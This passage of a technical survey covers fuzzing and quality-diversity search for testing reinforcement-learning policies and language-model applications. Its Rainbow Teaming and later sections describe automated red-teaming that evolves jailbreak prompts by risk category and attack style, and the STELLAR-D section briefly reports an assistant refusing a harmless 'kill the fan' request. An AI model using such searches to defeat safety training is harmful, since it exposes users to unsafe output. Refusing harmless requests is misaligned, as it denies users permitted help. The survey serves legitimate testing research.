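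The code also differed from the published method. It capped each fraction in the density formula at 1, so the product could never rise as a run got longer, which would tend to make long runs look new. It updated the model of single states with only the first state of each run, and the model of pairs with only a tenth of the states. Pang and colleagues explained the partial updates as a compromise between speed and accuracy.

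Mazouni and Gotlieb corrected the bugs, made a simpler fuzzer by removing the density calculations, and ran both versions three times on four tasks. The simpler fuzzer found more failures on ACAS Xu, Bipedal Walker and Coop Navi, and MDPFuzz found more in CARLA. When they left the Coop Navi bugs in, MDPFuzz found more failures on that task, as in the original paper, which suggests that the bugs had affected the published result.

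Speed explains part of the reversal. On the three tasks other than CARLA, the simpler fuzzer took less than 6 hours to run as many tests as MDPFuzz ran in 12. But the simpler fuzzer was also ahead from the start, so a lack of time can't be the only reason MDPFuzz did worse. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that unused density calculations had slowed the baseline in the original comparison.

They then reimplemented both fuzzers from the published pseudocode and added three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and driving a taxi around a grid to collect and deliver a passenger (Taxi). Each method had 5,000 tests, of which the fuzzers used 1,000 to fill their corpora. Each method ran for five sessions on every task except CARLA, where it ran for three. The random baseline sampled new starting states throughout.

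Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing on six of the seven tasks. On the seventh, Lunar Lander, all three methods did equally well. Only about 0.5 per cent of starting states led to failure, so 5,000 random tests would find about 25 failures. The researchers ran the policy from four million evenly spaced starting states and found that the failures were concentrated in certain regions. A fuzzer that mutates its seeds should be able to exploit such regions, but neither fuzzer did.

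Density guidance did not increase the number of failures found on any task. Without it, the fuzzer found 175 per cent more failures on ACAS Xu, though its results there varied a lot between sessions, and 33 per cent more in CARLA. Both versions had the same number of tests, so the time spent calculating densities does not explain these differences. Those calculations also more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA, where the simulation is slow.

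The CARLA results remain unsettled. MDPFuzz did better there with the original code but worse with the new implementation. The two experiments used different versions of the density formula, and one gave both methods equal time while the other gave them equal numbers of tests. With three sessions per method, chance could also explain either result.

Poor settings don't seem to explain why density guidance failed. The researchers tried thresholds of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0, then 20 combinations of the number of curves in each mixture and the models' update speed. Some low values helped slightly on some tasks, but no combination was best overall. They advise against using MDPFuzz's density model, but caution that other kinds of guidance need their own studies.

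### What the count of failures leaves out

The replication mainly counts failures, but density guidance should help most with finding different kinds of failure. In the BehAVExplor experiments, for example, behaviour guidance increased the number of kinds of violation, but counting only the total number of violations would have made it look harmful.

Mazouni and Gotlieb plotted the failures they found using t-SNE, a method that maps data with many dimensions onto a two-dimensional plot. In CARLA and Coop Navi, the failures from random testing were widely spread, while those from both fuzzers were concentrated in clusters that random testing covered less. On ACAS Xu, each method appeared to find some failures that the others missed. The other four tasks showed no clear difference between the methods.

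These pictures are weak evidence about kinds of failure because they show the starting states, not what the policy did, and two very different starts can lead to the same crash. The flattening also loses a lot of detail, since a starting state in CARLA consists of 406 numbers. Still, nothing in the pictures suggests that density guidance made the failures more varied.

### Rewarding varied behaviour more directly

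*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group, compared random testing and MDPFuzz with MAP-Elites and novelty search. MAP-Elites favoured runs with low reward within each behaviour cell, while novelty search ignored the reward. The study ran each method for ten sessions of 5,000 tests, using Lunar Lander, Bipedal Walker and Taxi.

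Each behaviour descriptor had only two numbers. For Lunar Lander, they were the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. For Bipedal Walker, they were the robot's average distance from the goal and the average angle of its body. For Taxi, they were the number of actions before pickup and the number from pickup to drop-off. The researchers fixed all randomness in the simulators, so each starting state always led to the same behaviour.

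The table gives the difference from random testing in the number of failing starting states found.

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | up to +206% | up to +152% | about equal |
| Bipedal Walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Taxi | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

To measure variety, the researchers placed the runs in a grid of 50 by 50 cells and counted the cells with at least one failure. On Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites found failures in 189 per cent more cells than random testing, and novelty search in 138 per cent more. MDPFuzz did no better than random testing there, despite its density guidance. On the other two tasks, no method differed significantly from random testing.

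This measure favours MAP-Elites because it uses the same grid that MAP-Elites tries to fill. On Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites found about 3.1 times as many failures as random testing, and these fell in about 2.9 times as many cells. The extra failures were therefore not just repeats of the same landing, but MAP-Elites did not cover more cells per failure than random testing.

A second measure, which doesn't depend on the grid, gave a less favourable result. The researchers computed the average distance from each failing run's final state to the three nearest others. On Lunar Lander, these distances were up to 30 per cent shorter for the two diversity-seeking methods than for random testing. The researchers suggest that the spacecraft touched down in many different places but then often hit the same edge of the terrain. That could be one kind of failure or several, depending on whether the fault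 lies in the descent or in what the policy does on the ground. Part of the difference may also come from the number of failures, because points in a larger set tend to lie closer together.

On Taxi, by contrast, the final states of MDPFuzz's failing runs were up to 50 per cent farther apart than those from random testing. This is the best sign in either study that MDPFuzz's guidance might add variety. However, MDPFuzz also found fewer failures, which tends to increase the distances, and the researchers didn't run the version without density guidance.

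The Taxi counts also conflict with the replication, in which MDPFuzz found more failures than random testing. The two studies mutated the starting states differently, and the diversity study counted distinct failing states, which may explain some of the discrepancy. A result on one small task seems to be weak evidence.

Lunar Lander provides the clearest evidence that behaviour guidance can help. In the replication, the fuzzer guided only by low reward, with no novelty score, just matched random testing there with the same number of tests. Novelty search, which ignored reward, found up to two and a half times as many failures as random testing. The descriptor probably explains why this guidance worked and MDPFuzz's did not. MDPFuzz models every raw state in the run, whereas novelty search and MAP-Elites compare two numbers that people chose because they matter in a landing. The study did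 not compare MAP-Elites with and without its behaviour cells, which would have tested the effect of behaviour guidance directly.

A poor choice of the two numbers can make a search find fewer failures than random testing. Mazouni and colleagues tried four pairs of measurements on Bipedal Walker. MAP-Elites found between 11.5 and 30 per cent more failures than random testing with all four. Novelty search ranged from about 20 per cent fewer failures than random testing to 90 per cent more. A search that also follows the reward is therefore a better choice when the tester isn't sure which pair to use.

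### Predicting failures without running the tests

All the methods so far run every candidate in the simulator. A surrogate is a faster model that predicts the outcome, so the tester can search through thousands of candidates and run only the promising ones. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* introduces INDAGO, which builds its surrogate from the log of the policy's own training. The log records the starting configuration of each episode and whether the policy failed. INDAGO trains a small neural network on these pairs to predict the probability of failure, then searches for configurations with a high predicted probability. By default, the search starts from configurations in which the policy failed during training.

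This can lead to many similar failures, because a search guided only by the prediction can stay in one region where it is high. *The Pursuit of Diversity* presents INDAGO-Nexus, which adds a second objective, the distance between a candidate and the tests already chosen. The search evolves 50 candidates for up to 50 generations, picks one from the Pareto front, adds it to the archive of chosen tests and starts again. INDAGO-Nexus measures distance between configurations rather than behaviours, because no test has run yet.

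The researchers compared the two tools on a parking car, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car that has to stay on a track, with 50 sessions for each tool and task. They counted unique failures by clustering the recorded behaviour of the failing runs, which was position over time for the cars and body height for the humanoid.

INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 7 kinds of failure per session in parking, and INDAGO found 5. For the self-driving car, the medians were 5.5 and 3. For the humanoid, both tools had a median of 1. INDAGO found more failures in total in parking, 14.5 against 10, so counting failures instead of kinds of failure would have reversed the ranking there. The search compared inputs and the evaluation compared behaviour, so INDAGO-Nexus was not scored by the descriptor it used to search.

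It is less clear that input diversity caused the improvement. For the self-driving car, INDAGO-Nexus's failing inputs were no more evenly spread over clusters than INDAGO's (an entropy of 57 against 62), although the car's behaviour on them was more varied. The number of kinds also varied widely between sessions, with a median of 5.5 and an interquartile range of 6.

In parking, the search did best when it picked the test at the "knee" of the Pareto front, the point that balances the two objectives. When it picked the candidate with the highest predicted chance of failure, it found only 3 or 4 kinds of failure, fewer than INDAGO. The study has no random baseline of its own, so it can't show how much either tool gained over random testing.

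The researchers also report that INDAGO-Nexus reached its first failure up to 67 per cent sooner than INDAGO, but this comparison may be unreliable. INDAGO's times hardly varied over 50 sessions (an interquartile range of 0.03 around 150.53 in parking). The time a random search takes to find a failure would normally vary more, so these figures may reflect a fixed time limit instead.

### Imagining the whole run

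*DreamTest* replaces INDAGO's yes-or-no classifier with a world model, a neural network that predicts how a run will unfold. It learns from every step in the training log: what the policy observed, what it did, what reward it received and whether the episode ended. Given a new configuration, it generates several imagined runs and computes a failure score,

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_t S_{k,t-1}\,\hat d_{k,t}\,\hat y_{k,t}$$

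where $K$ is the number of imagined runs, $S_{k,t-1}$ is the predicted probability that run $k$ is still going after step $t-1$, $\hat d_{k,t}$ is the probability that it ends at step $t$, and $\hat y_{k,t}$ is the predicted chance that such an ending is a failure. Suppose one imagined run has a 20 per cent chance of ending at the first step, with a failure prediction of 0.5, and otherwise ends at the second, with a prediction of 0.9. Its score is $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.82$.

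Imagining the run helps when the outcome depends on a long interaction. The experiments compared DreamTest with a version that learned from the same records but didn't imagine the run. They measured how well each version ranked failures above passes, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores the failure rate. For a self-driving car in the DonkeyCar simulator, DreamTest scored 0.393 and the other version scored 0.177. For the humanoid, the two were about equal (0.210 and 0.205), probably because its starting posture largely determines whether it falls.

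The study also shows that failures in the training log can be poor seeds for a search, because the policy kept improving after it made those mistakes. When the researchers reran logged configurations with the finished policy, at least 71 of the 132 recorded parking failures passed, as did at least 439 of the humanoid's 836. Many configurations that had passed in training now failed. A tester should therefore rerun the old failures before using them as seeds.

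### What counts as a novel failure

Search can also return logged failures unchanged, so a failure counts as novel in the DreamTest experiments only if its configuration, rounded to four decimal places, differs from every one in the log. Each method proposed 50 tests for the simulator in each of ten sessions. The researchers combined each surrogate with up to three search algorithms: ranking 3,000 fresh candidates, a genetic algorithm and hill climbing (repeated small changes that raise the score). The table gives the average number of novel failures for the best combination in each group.

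| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest, ten models averaged | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best rival surrogate, ten models averaged | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| DreamTest, one model | 10.2 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| Best rival surrogate, one model | 5.4 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| INDAGO-Nexus | 5.7 | – | – |
| Best of random testing and MDPFuzz | 0.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |

With ten models, DreamTest found 29, 22 and 79 per cent more novel failures than the strongest competing method, though the difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Averaging ten models also helped a lot on its own. In parking and for the humanoid, averaging ten of INDAGO's simple classifiers found more novel failures than a single DreamTest model, so a tester who already uses INDAGO could try averaging first.

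The genetic algorithm's results on DonkeyCar show why the definition of novelty matters. Guided by DreamTest, it produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, about three times as many as ranking. But on average 33.0 of these were exact replays of failures in the log, and only 3.8 were novel. The novel failures covered an average of 1.1 clusters of behaviour, compared with 4.8 for ranking. The researchers suggest that the accurate model kept the search in a dense region of failures around its starting road. Some less accurate surrogates found more novel failures with the same algorithm, perhaps because their errors pushed the search elsewhere.

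Excluding exact replays is still a weak test of novelty, because a configuration that differs from a logged failure by 0.001 in one number counts as novel even if the car crashes in the same way. The researchers therefore also grouped the recorded behaviour into 2 to 40 clusters. DreamTest covered the most clusters in most settings, with DonkeyCar as the main exception.

The comparison with random testing and MDPFuzz is less informative than it looks in the table. Fifty tests give MDPFuzz almost no chance to learn from earlier runs, since the replication used 1,000 just to fill MDPFuzz's corpus. The DonkeyCar figure for random testing, fewer than one failure, is also puzzling. About 12.8 per cent of the logged configurations failed when rerun, so 50 random roads from the same distribution should produce about six failures. The random roads may have been easier than the logged ones.

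Counting only simulator runs also leaves out the time spent training the surrogate. Training one DreamTest model for DonkeyCar took about an hour, so training ten in turn takes about ten hours. At roughly 30 seconds per simulation, a random tester could run 1,200 tests in that time. Even at 0.7 failures per 50 tests, it would find about 17 failures, more than the 12.2 that DreamTest found. The models become worthwhile if the tester reuses them for many sessions, or if each test takes a lot of time or money, as on a physical robot.

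DreamTest's search doesn't reward new behaviour, but its imagined runs could in principle supply a behaviour descriptor before any test is run. The predictions may be too rough for that. After 30 steps, the typical error for DonkeyCar was 0.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 for simply predicting the average training run. Likely failures can still be ranked despite such errors, but a diversity score would often count the errors as differences in behaviour.

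## Testing language-model applications and agents

A fuzzer can test a chatbot, a voice assistant or a group of tool-using agents with the same loop it uses for a driving system, but text makes several of the steps harder. Moving a van by ten metres usually gives another valid scene, while swapping a word in a request can turn it into nonsense or a different request. Many testing tools therefore use a second language model to write the new text.

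Answers also vary between runs, because a language model usually chooses each word partly at random. The way a tester counts repeated attempts can therefore change the result. If a prompt has a 20 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer on each attempt, a tester who tries it four times and counts any harmful answer as a failure has a 59 per cent chance of recording one.

The oracle is the hardest part to replace. A collision can be detected as a distance of zero, but there is no such formula for detecting harmful, unhelpful or false answers. The oracle is therefore often another language model, called a judge, that grades the answer. Judges make mistakes, so a search for bad grades will find some acceptable answers that were graded badly, along with the real failures.

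### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was an early use of a quality-diversity archive on language models. It searches for prompts that make a model give unsafe answers despite its safety training. It keeps a MAP-Elites archive with ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, on one axis and ten attack styles, such as role play or misspelling, on the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination.

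At each step, the program picks a stored prompt at random and chooses a different cell as the target, favouring cells whose current prompt works poorly. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the target's risk category and then its attack style. The program discards the result if it shares too many word sequences with its parent. Otherwise, the system under test answers the new prompt, and a judge compares this answer several times with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The program keeps whichever prompt produced the less safe answer as the cell's current prompt.

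Unlike ordinary MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming chooses a prompt's cell before it runs the test, so a prompt filed under "role play" may not contain any role play. Both axes describe the prompt rather than the system's behaviour, which affects the search only through the judge.

Samvelyan and colleagues ran 2,000 search steps against each of four small models from 2023 and 2024. With GPT-4 as the judge, about 92 per cent of the prompts in the final archives succeeded against the two Llama models, and 98 per cent against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search had already removed weaker prompts from these archives, so the figures are not estimates of how often the models fail in use.

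Two ablations suggest that the archive itself helped. One version wrote every prompt from scratch instead of mutating stored ones, and the other mutated prompts only within their own cells. Both had lower success rates against Llama 2, probably because a prompt that works in one cell often needs only small changes to work in another.

A full grid can still contain many near copies. Removing the filter that compares each prompt with its parent raised the success rate from 92 to 99 per cent, but it also raised the prompts' self-BLEU, a measure of how much wording they share, from 0.42 to 0.79.

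The researchers also used the prompts to repair Llama 2. They collected 1,500 from 15 archives, trained the model to refuse 1,200 of them and tested it on the other 300. The success rate of those 300 prompts fell from 92 to 0.3 per cent, but a new search against the retrained model reached 39 per cent. The held-back prompts came from searches against the old model, so testing on them couldn't establish what a search would find in the new one. After a repair, a tester should therefore repeat the search as well as replay the saved failures.

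### Later archives of prompts

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold many prompts. A judge estimates the probability that an answer is unsafe, and the program keeps every prompt that scores above 0.6. In the paper's main comparison, against the model Ministral-8B, RainbowPlus produced 10,418 prompts with a success rate of 95.55 per cent, while Rainbow Teaming produced 100 prompts with a success rate of 54.36 per cent.

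The difference in the number of prompts follows from the design, since Rainbow Teaming's grid has 100 cells and holds one prompt in each. The two RainbowPlus figures also come from different versions of the tool, and the success rate of 95.55 per cent belongs to the one that selects only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. Dang and colleagues measured diversity on that version too, because the calculation would have taken too long on the full collection, and found its prompts about as varied as Rainbow Teaming's. The diversity of the other ten thousand prompts is unknown.

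Other successors changed what the search varies. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) searches for varied attackers instead of varied prompts. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) searches over attack strategies and labels each cell by strategy and encoding. The search space is smaller, but developers can sort the results more easily. *T-MAP* (2026) applies a grid of risks and styles to tool-using agents. It records the agent's reasoning, actions and tool outputs, and searches for prompts that lead to harmful actions as well as harmful words.

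In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) replaced the grid with "species", groups of similar prompts that form during the search. They compared two measures of similarity, the distance between text embeddings and a separate model's estimate of whether each prompt implies the other. They also compared two ways of grouping prompts. The first puts a prompt in a species if it is close to the species' best member. The second follows chains of neighbours, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, all three can share a species even if A and C are not very similar.

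Shelar and Desell ran each of the four combinations ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run. Chains combined with the implication measure produced a few large species that mixed unrelated topics. In every combination, the highest-scoring prompts became less varied as the search went on, and keeping more species did not reliably prevent this. The number of species, like the number of filled cells, can therefore stay high while the best tests grow more alike. They also caution that a difference between two prompts doesn't show that the model behaves differently on them.

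### How STELLAR-D searches

STELLAR-D, by Sorokin and colleagues, tests complete applications, such as an in-car assistant that finds restaurants. The failures it detects therefore include both unsafe answers and ordinary mistakes, such as ignoring the minimum rating the driver asked for.

The program mutates a list of features, and a language model writes a request from that list. Some features describe the content of the request, some its style, and some the damage done to it, such as missing words or filler like "uh". For example, the language model wrote "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4" from a list that specified a bar, Italian food, a rating of 4, a polite tone and no damage.

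Features with a natural order become fractions. For example, in the list of ratings 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, the rating 4 becomes 0.25. Unordered features, such as the kind of venue, get a plain index and separate mutation rules, so that the search doesn't treat a hospital as closer to a bar than to a restaurant because of their positions in the list. The search creates new tests by changing single features or swapping them between two tests. For example, a request for an Italian restaurant and one for a German bar can exchange cuisines.

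The application answers the request, and the program computes the scores. In the navigation study, the first score is the quality of the answer,

$$f_1 = 0.55R + 0.30D + 0.15P$$

where a judge grades whether the answer addresses the request ($R$), how clear and concise it is ($D$) and whether it offers a next step ($P$). The second score compares the venues returned with the driver's requirements, without using a judge. A test fails if either score is below 0.75. Suppose each grade runs from 0 to 1. An answer that fully addresses the request ($R = 1$), is slightly wordy ($D = 0.5$) and offers no next step ($P = 0$) scores 0.70, so it counts as a failure even if the restaurant is exactly right. That may suit a car manufacturer, but readers should not assume that every failure in the study is a wrong answer.

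The third score is the distance from the request to the nearest one in an archive of earlier failures. A new failure joins the archive if this distance is above 0.2. The search algorithm, NSGA-II, uses Pareto selection to look for low quality and high distance together. Among tests where none dominates another, it prefers those whose scores lie in less crowded regions.

The program also replaces some non-failing tests with new ones at regular intervals to keep the search from narrowing. Standard STELLAR-D draws the replacements at random. A variant, STELLAR-DS, draws a batch of candidates for each replacement and takes the one farthest from the archive.

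The distance doesn't include the answers, so a rude request for a bar and a polite one for a museum may be far apart even if both lead to the same failure, with the assistant ignoring the rating. Two nearly identical requests might also produce different failures, such as recommending an invented restaurant and recommending a real one that has closed. Because the program removes requests that are too similar, it may miss one of these failures.

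### What the guided search found

Sorokin and colleagues tested the safety of standalone language models, along with two navigation assistants and two assistants that control functions such as lights and heating. One assistant of each kind was open-source and the other came from BMW. Varying the language model gave 18 configurations in total. They ran each method for six two-hour sessions per configuration. The paper reports over a million tests, but the design implies 576 sessions, which at the paper's own figure of about 900 tests per session gives only about 520,000.

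The random baseline drew feature combinations at random and turned them into requests with the same kind of generator. A combinatorial baseline covered combinations of four features at a time. The undiversified search, STELLAR, looked only for failures.

In the safety test of GPT-4o, STELLAR found an average of 216 failures per session, compared with 96 for STELLAR-D, 114 for STELLAR-DS and 77 for random testing. Guided search beat random testing in most of the 18 configurations. On BMW's car-control assistant with GPT-5, however, random testing found 32 failures, while the two diversified versions found 31 and 29. On the open-source car-control assistant with GPT-4o, the combinatorial baseline found 61, while the diversified versions found 49 and 43.

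The paper's text reports no statistically relevant difference between the undiversified and diversified searches in the safety study, which is hard to reconcile with its table. For GPT-4o, the averages are 216 and 96, with spreads of only 17 and 9. If all six sessions of one method beat all six of the other, the Mann-Whitney test gives a p of about 0.002. The table supports the abstract's statement that diversified search detects fewer failures, although the paper's conclusion describes the detection rates as comparable.

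To compare variety, the researchers clustered all the failures by the embedding of each request together with its answer, then drew equal-sized samples from each method's failures. The table gives the average percentage of clusters that each method's sample covered.

| System | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | Random | Combinatorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 50 | 60 | 58 | 65 | 61 |
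| Navigation, open source | 75 | 84 | 86 | 82 | 85 |
| Navigation, BMW | 94 | 98 | 99 | 94 | 94 |
| Car control, open source | 47 | 47 | 50 | 54 | 28 |
| Car control, BMW | 95 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 95 |
| Average | 72 | 77 | 78 | 78 | 73 |

Rewarding distance restored much of the variety that the undiversified search had lost, but the failures it found were no more varied on average than those from random testing. Random testing found clearly more varied failures on safety and on the open-source car-control assistant. On the two BMW systems, nearly every method reached nearly every cluster, so those results barely distinguish the methods.

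The paper gives no coverage figures for whole sessions. STELLAR-DS usually found more failures than random testing over a whole session, so it may have reached more clusters in total, even on a system where random testing leads in the table.

Clusters of text also differ from kinds of fault. An expert with seven years' experience reviewed 20 tests from each cluster for one configuration, BMW's car-control assistant with GPT-5, and merged related clusters into six types of failure. The most common was carrying out only part of a request. In a rarer type, the assistant refused a harmless request, apparently because the user had asked it to "kill the fan". The paper doesn't compare the methods by these six types, although doing so would have shown more directly whether diverse requests led to diverse faults.

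### How a search collects the judge's mistakes

Sorokin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and compared its verdicts with human labels. Its F1 score, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.79 for safety, 0.71 for navigation and 0.96 for car control. F1 combines precision, the share of reported failures that are real, with recall, the share of real failures that the judge reports.

A judge with a high F1 on a labelled set can still report mostly false failures, because precision falls as real failures become rarer. Suppose a judge flags 90 per cent of bad answers and 5 per cent of good ones. On a set in which half the answers are bad, its F1 is 0.92. If an application fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, the same judge flags 45 of those failures and about 48 of the 950 good answers, so more than half of its reports are false.

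A guided search can make this worse. If the judge tends to mark down good answers to slangy requests, slang lowers the failure score that the search tries to minimise. The search then keeps slangy requests and combines them with new venues and cuisines. It may end up with a large and varied collection of reported failures in which the application did nothing wrong. Rewarding diversity spreads the judge's mistake over more topics.

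Random testing also produces false reports of failure, though it doesn't search for them. When an application seldom fails, most of the failures that random testing reports may be false, and these can occur on any topic. This may have made random testing's failures look more varied in the STELLAR-D study. The published figures aren't enough to determine how large the effect was.

For the two assistants, the judge was checked on small samples. For navigation, ten people rated 30 pairs of requests and answers. A judge that is right on 22 of 30 pairs could have a true accuracy of about 55 to 86 per cent. GPT-4o-mini also helped generate those pairs, so they may differ from the unusual requests that a search finds. The same model graded answers during and after the search, so a grading mistake that guided the search would probably remain in the final count.

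The oracle is more reliable where it doesn't need a judge. The navigation tool compares the returned venues with the request, and the car-control tool compares the final state of the lights, windows and heating with the intended state. These rules can also be wrong, but they don't depend on how a model rates the wording.

Even a correct rule can give a false report if the generated request is faulty. Two experts reviewed 50 navigation requests and accepted 93.5 per cent of them on average. At that rate, about 58 of the 900 requests in a session would be invalid. The undiversified search found 47 failures per session on the open-source navigation assistant with GPT-4o. Invalid requests could account for enough of these failures to matter, although many presumably pass and the researchers removed some.

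Some of the paper's examples show the difficulty. In one, a driver asks the car to "turn the headlights", without saying "on" or "off", and the assistant's leaving them off counts as a failure. In another, the assistant closes the windows and reports switching off the headlights, supposedly without being asked. The same answer appears under a different type of failure, with a longer request in which the driver complains that the windows are open and the headlights are on. These two examples look like the same run, with the end of the request missing from one.

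In red teaming, measured success can depend heavily on the choice of judge. Samvelyan and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for a set of 100 harmful behaviours and graded the answers with two classifiers, which counted 8 and 66 successes. In their cybersecurity experiment, the automatic judge marked all the prompts in the archives as successful, while human experts accepted between 80 and 94 per cent. Human raters disagreed with each other on about 17 per cent of a sample of safety verdicts, so part of the gap reflects unclear cases.

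A tester can estimate how much the judge's errors distort a comparison between methods by having people label a random sample of the failures each method reported during its search, without knowing which method found them. Suppose one method reports 200 failures and people confirm 40 of a sample of 100, while another reports 100 and people check them all and confirm 90. The first method found about 80 real failures and the second found 90, so the second found more despite reporting fewer. Labelling some of the passes as well reveals failures that the judge missed.

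Grading the final results with a different judge, preferably from another model family, also helps. Dang and colleagues searched with one version of the safety classifier Llama Guard and evaluated with a larger version, but the two may share blind spots because the same developer built them for the same task. The tester can also grade one stored answer ten times, then collect and grade ten fresh answers to the same request. If the stored answer's grades vary, the judge is unstable. If only the fresh answers' grades vary, the application is probably inconsistent.

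### FLARE: fuzzing groups of agents

Some applications divide a task among several language-model agents. One, ShortsMaker, produces short videos using a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director, each a model with its own instructions. In one failure, the director finished the video but couldn't end the session because a setting prevented any agent from speaking twice in a row, so the agents kept exchanging messages in a loop.

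*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuzzer for such systems. The fuzzer first gives the application's source code to a language model, which writes a specification of correct behaviour and a list of possible behaviours. The list includes what each agent can do alone, such as generating the images or calling the tool that assembles the video, and the orders in which the agents may act. If the voice actor and the graphic designer can both start once the script is ready, either can go first, so there are two valid orders.

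FLARE then runs the application and uses a language model to match the trace to entries on the list. If a test covers an entry for the first time, the fuzzer becomes more likely to reuse that test's seed and kind of mutation. The behaviour descriptor is thus a set of labels, and a test is new if it adds a label.

The mutations keep the task the same, because a different task would need a different specification. They change one agent's randomness setting, replace its model, or reorder the agents where the application allows it. Some failures may therefore occur only with a model the developer never intended to use. Rerunning each failed test with the original settings would identify these cases.

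Hui and colleagues tested FLARE on 16 small open-source applications, each with 80 to 550 lines of code, built with AutoGen, a framework for multi-agent systems. FLARE covered 96.9 per cent of the valid orders between agents, compared with 87.4 per cent for the existing fuzzers. Within agents, coverage was nearly the same, at 91.1 per cent for FLARE (91.4 per cent in the results table) and 90.1 per cent for the existing fuzzers. They attribute this small difference to current agents being simple and showing most of their behaviours in ordinary use.

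FLARE reported 61 failures, of which 56 were specific to agents and 5 were ordinary crashes. The paper's introduction gives 61 agent-specific failures and 5 crashes, which counts the crashes twice. The 56 agent-specific failures consist of 25 failures to carry out a task correctly, 16 problems with tools, 11 sessions that ended wrongly or not at all, and 4 cases in which agents acted in the wrong order. In one failure, an agent told to analyse properties in Rome processed data for Milan.

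The existing fuzzers found between 2 and 6 crashes each and none of the other failures. They could detect only crashes, so some of their runs may have contained the same agent failures unnoticed. The comparison therefore mainly shows the value of FLARE's oracle, and applying that oracle to the other fuzzers' logs would have made it fairer. The study also includes no test of FLARE without coverage guidance, so it doesn't show whether looking for new behaviours helped to find any of the 56 failures.

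The oracle consists of two language models. One looks for violations of the specification, the other reviews its findings, and they exchange messages until they agree or run out of rounds. People examined the 64 parts of the specifications and found problems in three. The paper describes no similar human check of the failures. Agreement between the two models is weak evidence that a failure is real, because both receive the same logs and specification and may misread them in the same way.

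### Coverage of a list that a model wrote

In FLARE, a language model lists the behaviours that count towards coverage, so the percentage depends on how it writes the list. Suppose it lists ten behaviours for an agent and nine occur in the tests, for a coverage of 90 per cent. Another model might divide one of those nine into three, all of which occur, and coverage would rise to 11 out of 12, or 92 per cent, with the same tests. If that model instead added five strange behaviours that never occur, coverage would fall to 9 out of 15, or 60 per cent.

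The list can also omit things the agent does. Finding a new and dangerous behaviour that the model didn't list can't raise the coverage. Coverage of 100 per cent means that every behaviour on the list appeared in some trace, not that the traces show everything the application can do. This is a serious limitation, because fuzzing is most useful for finding behaviour that nobody listed.

FLARE's list of behaviours within agents includes three kinds of misbehaviour: falling silent for three turns, continuing without purpose after the work is done, and drifting away from the assigned task. An application that never misbehaves therefore can't reach full coverage. Without these entries, both FLARE and the best existing fuzzer covered 100 per cent of the list. The small gap between them comes entirely from how much misbehaviour they provoked, or how much the matching model reported.

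Hui and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3 Pro instead of GPT-4.1 as the model behind FLARE. Coverage fell from 96.9 to 90.6 per cent between agents and from 91.4 to 81.6 per cent within agents. They describe coverage as stable, but the figures they quote in support nearly match the table's values for code coverage. The drop within agents is several times as large as FLARE's lead over the existing fuzzers.

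The model wrote the list, matched the traces and judged the failures, so the experiment can't show which of these steps caused the change. With Gemini, FLARE had lower coverage but reported more agent-specific failures, 67 instead of 56.

A tester can still use such a list to steer a fuzzer, since even an imperfect list may lead the fuzzer to situations it would otherwise miss. To compare two fuzzers, the tester should fix the list in advance and use the same matching model for both. People should review the entries, and the program should save every trace that matches none of them. If many traces go unmatched, the list is incomplete. Matching some traces several times shows whether a behaviour is new or has only received a different label. A program could check many of the valid orders without a model, because the log records the order in which agents acted.

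### Checking tool calls with rules

For some agents, a rule can replace the judge. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis*, test whether a model follows regulations when it calls tools for banking, healthcare or a smart home. They use a language model to turn the regulations into formulas in temporal logic, which describes the order of events. All the formulas follow one of two patterns:

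$$\neg\big((\neg P_1)\,\mathcal{U}\,P_2\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \square\,(P_1 \rightarrow \diamond P_2)$$

The first means that $P_2$ must not happen before $P_1$. For example, an agent must not grant access before it has verified the user. The second means that whenever $P_1$ happens, $P_2$ must follow at some point. For example, an agent that changes a patient's record must then log the change.

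A fuzzer then builds correct sequences of tool calls. It proposes one call at a time, rejects any that can't run or would break a rule, and backs up when it gets stuck. Suppose it builds the sequence "create user, verify, grant access". The program hides the "verify" step and has a language model write the request "Create a user and grant them access". The system under test receives this request, the tool descriptions and the regulations, and must add the missing "verify" step.

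Taken literally, the published check would prevent the fuzzer from building some valid sequences, because it requires every formula to hold after each new call. If a change to a record must be followed by a log entry, the formula fails just after the change, and the fuzzer would reject the change before it could add the entry. The actual program presumably treats the requirement as pending until the sequence ends.

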